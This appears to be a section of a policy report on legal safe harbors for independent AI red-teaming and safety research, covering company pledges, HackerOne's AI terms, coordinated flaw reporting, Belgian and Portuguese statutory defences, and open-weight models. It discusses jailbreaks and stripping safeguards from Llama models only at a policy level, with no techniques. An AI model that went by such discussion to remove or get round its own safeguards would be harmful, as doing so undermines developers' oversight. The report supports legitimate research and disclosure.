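Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had legal safe harbors for security research, such as finding a way into other users' accounts. Cohere allowed people to stress-test its models but did not promise them legal protection. The paper's table lists no safe harbor for Google, Inflection or Midjourney, although its main text seems to count Google among the companies that had one. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a process for appealing a ban.

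There is less evidence that these policies changed anyone's research. The team knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect them. In informal conversations, team members and their colleagues also observed that some researchers chose tamer topics or shared results only with people they knew. The conversations left a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped when applying for access. The team acknowledged that this sample left out people who had been too worried to start.

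More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the open letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* describes them as researchers, academics, creatives, journalists and legal professionals. The letter's organisers explained in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it concentrated on hosted models with millions of users, so its signatories weren't mainly seeking protection for research on open models.

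OpenAI had already responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". This was progress, but the word "academic" makes it unclear whether a hobbyist who studies safety is protected. Nearly a year after the letter, several of its organisers reported in the Stanford brief that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

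Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked at a much larger group of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found disclosure policies at 168 of them, and 48 of those policies mentioned AI. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of the others. In total, about 54 companies, or one in five of the sample, had such a clause.

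Even those clauses may not cover safety research. Piao and colleagues found 11 policies that discussed jailbreaks, but only three accepted reports of them. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, which is a reasonable test for security flaws but a poor one for safety problems. If a safe harbor covers only work within a programme's scope, someone who studies jailbreaks could follow every rule and still have no protection.

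Since then, companies have mostly added programmes they run themselves. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Meta's bounties now cover some catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic has offered safety researchers free use of its models under its standard usage policies (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research*, 2025), so the offer doesn't give them permission to do anything new.

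A public bounty can be more open to hobbyists than an academic access scheme because it rewards good reports regardless of who sends them. But the company chooses the topics and grades the reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* adds that most channels for reporting jailbreaks require overly broad non-disclosure agreements. An independent researcher who signs one may be paid but unable to publish the findings.

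### One flaw, many developers

A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. A researcher who reports it to a dozen developers has to fill in a separate form for each and trust each one's legal department. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) announced a plan to deal with this, which is set out in a longer paper by 34 authors.

Under the plan, researchers would report each flaw on a standard form, listing the system they tested, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and how often it occurs. A central office would send the report to everyone the flaw affects, including developers, hosting sites and companies that build products on the model, and later release it to the public. Developers would also accept anonymous reports.

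Under this plan's safe harbor, a developer would commit not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules. The company would then have to find a violation, which helps a hobbyist who kept poor records.

This arrangement suits open models better than reporting to one company at a time. Meta can't repair a copy of Llama on somebody else's server, but the people who run that server can add a filter or switch to another model if they hear about the problem. But the central office would have to find those people first, and nobody has a complete list of who runs an open model.

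In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, a free website where anyone can report a flaw in an AI system by answering as few as six questions (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). The site asks at the start whether a report involves child sexual abuse material. If someone answers yes, it directs them to the authorities instead of accepting the material. At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It makes reporting easier, but a report sent through it carries no legal protection unless the recipient has promised some.

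### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, released a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorized, not take legal action over it, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if someone else sues them (HackerOne, 2026). The safe harbor covers tests of unwanted outputs and of ways around safeguards, which many older policies leave out.

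The terms avoid some of the weaknesses that Longpre and colleagues found. A company can't decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith, and it can't withdraw protection from work that has already qualified (HackerOne). Researchers don't have to belong to a university.

It is hard to find out which companies have adopted HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne page, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, but there doesn't seem to be a public list. The launch announcement names Anthropic, General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence as HackerOne customers, but they may not have adopted the AI terms.

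HackerOne's older safe harbor, which covers ordinary security research, gives some idea of how quickly its AI terms might spread. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the older safe harbor in 171 of 590 programmes (29%) in May 2026, about three and a half years after its launch. The audit's raw data are private, so the figure is hard to check. New HackerOne programmes now get the older terms by default, but companies have to switch the AI terms on, so those could well spread more slowly.

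### Prosecutors' policies and statutes

A company can't stop the state from prosecuting someone, but prosecutors can promise restraint, as the US Justice Department did for security research in 2022 and Dutch prosecutors did in 2013. Prosecutors can issue these policies quickly and at little expense, but a later administration can change them, and an American defendant can't enforce one in court. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the American policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

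A statutory defence is stronger because a court has to apply it. Belgium has had one for security researchers since February 2023. Under the current version, anyone may look for flaws in a Belgian organisation's systems without its permission, provided they:

- have no intention to cause harm or commit fraud;
- do only what is necessary and proportionate to show that a flaw exists;
- send a short report to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding the flaw, and a full one within 72 hours;
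- publish nothing about it without the centre's agreement.

Portugal adopted a similar defence in December 2025, and it took effect the following April. Researchers must report flaws immediately to the system's owner and the national authority and, within ten days of the repair, delete any data they obtained. They can't seek any financial gain beyond their normal professional pay. The law also rules out some methods, including phishing and stealing passwords.

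The UK security minister said in December 2025 that the government was working on a defence of this kind as part of its revision of the Computer Misuse Act. The defence doesn't appear to have become law.

The Belgian and Portuguese laws protect people based on how they behave, whoever employs them, but under the British scheme for testing whether models can produce child abuse images, a minister authorises particular testers. A hobbyist can use the Belgian defence without asking anyone first, although a 24-hour deadline is easier to meet for someone who does security research as a job than for someone who does it after work.

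Neither Belgium nor Portugal seems to have published a breakdown of who has used its defence. Belgium's cybersecurity centre should have most of the information, because researchers must report to it to qualify for the defence.

### What a safe harbor adds for open models

These protections mostly deal with access to other people's computers, so they do less for someone who downloads a model and runs it at home.

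| Form | Who has to respect it | How it can end | Value for private tests of a downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company promise | The company that made it | The company withdraws it | Removes the threat of a licence claim |
| Prosecutors' policy | The prosecutors who issued it | New leaders change it | Little, since there is no hacking to excuse |
| Defence to hacking charges | Courts and prosecutors | Legislators repeal it | Little, for the same reason |

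A developer's promise can help researchers. If Meta adopted the 2024 wording for Llama, it would exempt good-faith research from its ban on removing safeguards. HackerOne's terms are less certain to do this, because they cover only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Meta doesn't control a copy of Llama on a student's laptop, and whether it still owns anything there may depend on whether model weights can be copyrighted, which is unsettled.

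The technical promise matters less here, since Meta can't stop someone from running a model on their own computer. A researcher might still want such a promise from Hugging Face, which can take down models they upload, or from the company that rents them a machine.

The 90-day waiting period also makes less sense for an open model, since downloaded copies will be just as vulnerable when it ends. A better condition might give hosting sites and large users time to protect themselves and set separate rules for releasing altered weights.

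An older protection in European copyright law may fit open models better than the hacking defences do. Since 1991, EU law has let anyone with the right to use a program run it to observe, study and test how it works, and has voided contract terms that forbid this. If a set of weights counts as a computer program, a developer couldn't use its licence to stop a European user from running jailbreaks to study the model. The right probably wouldn't cover fine-tuning, because that changes the program. It also wouldn't cover a hobbyist in Berlin studying the image-reading Llama models, because Meta doesn't license those models to individuals in the EU.

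### A hobbyist, a student and a foreign lab

Suppose Meta adopts the 2024 commitments in full. A hobbyist in Ohio, a doctoral student in California and a lab in Singapore each remove the safeguards from a Llama model and want to publish the method and the altered weights.

| Risk | Who could remove it | Hobbyist | Doctoral student | Foreign lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta enforces its licence | Meta | Safe if they follow the rules | Same | Same, unless Meta excludes the lab's country |
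| A host bans the account | The host | No institution to vouch for them | The supervisor can vouch for them | Depends on whether the host recognises the lab |
| A stranger uses the weights to hurt someone | Nobody in advance | Pays for their own defence | The university may pay if this is part of a job | The employer may pay, under local rules |
| A publisher sues over copied text in the results | The publisher | Pays for their own defence | The university may help | Also faces local copyright law |
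| The output itself is illegal | The legislature | No protection from Meta | Same | Also faces its own country's criminal law |
| Private sharing needs an export licence | The US government | Has to work out the rules alone | The university has staff for this | Needs its American partner to get the licence |

Meta's promise therefore removes a risk that was already unlikely to end in court. It would probably matter most to the student, whose university's lawyers may insist on following the licence. The hobbyist gains less and still faces the more expensive risks alone.

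The lab in Singapore has to check whether the promise covers it. Piao and colleagues found that 38% of the policies that mentioned AI limited who could take part, often because of a person's country or export controls. Longpre and colleagues also wrote their proposal for American law and left other countries to future work.

A developer can sometimes ask other companies to make the same promise not to sue. Before GitHub passes details of a flaw to an affected company, it tells the researcher and gets the company's commitment not to sue. An open developer could get this commitment from businesses that build on its model, but not from a patient who is later injured, because nobody can identify that patient in advance.

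### Have safe harbors brought in new people?

Nobody appears to have measured the effects of safe harbor proposals. Longpre and colleagues wrote that these effects deserved more empirical analysis, but there has been little since.

In the most encouraging case, 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. The institute's staff judged their reports and paid cash for the good ones. Clear permission and the model's openness may have attracted participants, but the prize money and the hacker audience could also explain the turnout. There was no comparison group without a legal promise, so the event can't show how much that promise mattered.

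Research on bug bounties has a similar problem. Piao and colleagues cite studies in which bounties led people to report more flaws. But a bounty usually combines legal permission with a reward, and the same few experts could have submitted most of the extra reports.

The experiment in which security researchers asked 75 companies for permission tested how companies treat people who ask, so it also doesn't show whether a safe harbor promise brings in people who would never ask.

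HackerOne is in the best position to find out whether its AI terms attract new researchers. Companies adopt the terms at different times, and HackerOne presumably knows when each researcher submitted their first report. It could check whether the share of first-time reporters rises after a company adopts the terms, compared with similar companies that haven't adopted them yet. It would need to exclude companies that raised their bounties at the same time.

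The cost model gives a rough estimate of how a safe harbor would change who does the research. In the original example, academics faced a legal cost of $400 and hobbyists one of $7,000, including $3,000 for advice. If a safe harbor removes all risk of legal action, but only for academics, four more academics go ahead and no more hobbyists do, so the hobbyists' share falls from 24% to 23%. If it covers everyone but hobbyists still need a lawyer to understand it, 70 of the 100 hobbyists go ahead and their share rises to 41%. If it is worded plainly enough that they don't need a lawyer, all 100 go ahead and make up half of the field.

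These figures, like the ones they build on, are invented, and no real safe harbor removes every risk. But the figures suggest that who qualifies, and how easily researchers can tell whether they qualify, could matter more than how much protection a safe harbor promises.

### Objections

Some people worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Supporters reply that a legal safe harbor depends on what someone did, so a person who sold malware would lose its protection whatever they called themselves. That seems right for lawsuits, because a company has time to examine the evidence. Account bans are harder, because a company that waits for an appeal before banning a dangerous user may let them continue for weeks. The 2024 procedure therefore lets the company suspend the account first.

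The worry that bad actors would exploit a safe harbor is weaker for private tests of open models, because criminals who have downloaded the weights can already use them without the developer's permission, whatever the licence says. It is stronger for publishing altered models. If a safe harbor covered every altered model that came with a research paper, anyone could get protection by writing a short paper and uploading the weights. A developer could reasonably waive its claims over experiments and written findings while setting stricter conditions for releasing weights.

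Another objection is that the conditions favour people with credentials. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said less elite researchers feared losing their accounts and perhaps their chance of a job at the companies they tested. Yet when Longpre and colleagues drafted a procedure for suspended accounts, they included a question about institutional affiliation. They suggested approving some research groups outside universities, such as EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers on a chat server. If such groups could vouch for hobbyists, the problem would be smaller, but the groups would also have to answer for any misuse.

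Some credential requirements may be justified. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbors for researchers and auditors that depend on auditors following established best practices and that don't leave a gap in liability. Such conditions are sensible for auditors who see a company's secrets, but would be excessive for someone testing weights that anybody can download. If developers applied the same conditions to both, hobbyists would find it harder to qualify for protection.

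The objection that companies can withdraw their promises is harder to answer. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Those pledges would have been much harder to keep than a promise not to sue researchers, so they may be a poor guide to whether a safe harbor would last. A researcher who relied on a safe harbor could also argue in court that the company can't punish work done while the policy was in force. But a doctoral student needs protection for several years, and a company could change its policy before the student finishes.

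Open developers can make a more durable promise simply by releasing a model under the Apache licence. It lets anyone modify the model, sets no test of good faith, and its copyright licence is irrevocable by its terms. A red-teamer who has downloaded Qwen3 or gpt-oss under it needs no further permission from the developer to remove the safeguards, though the developer can still put stricter terms on its next model.
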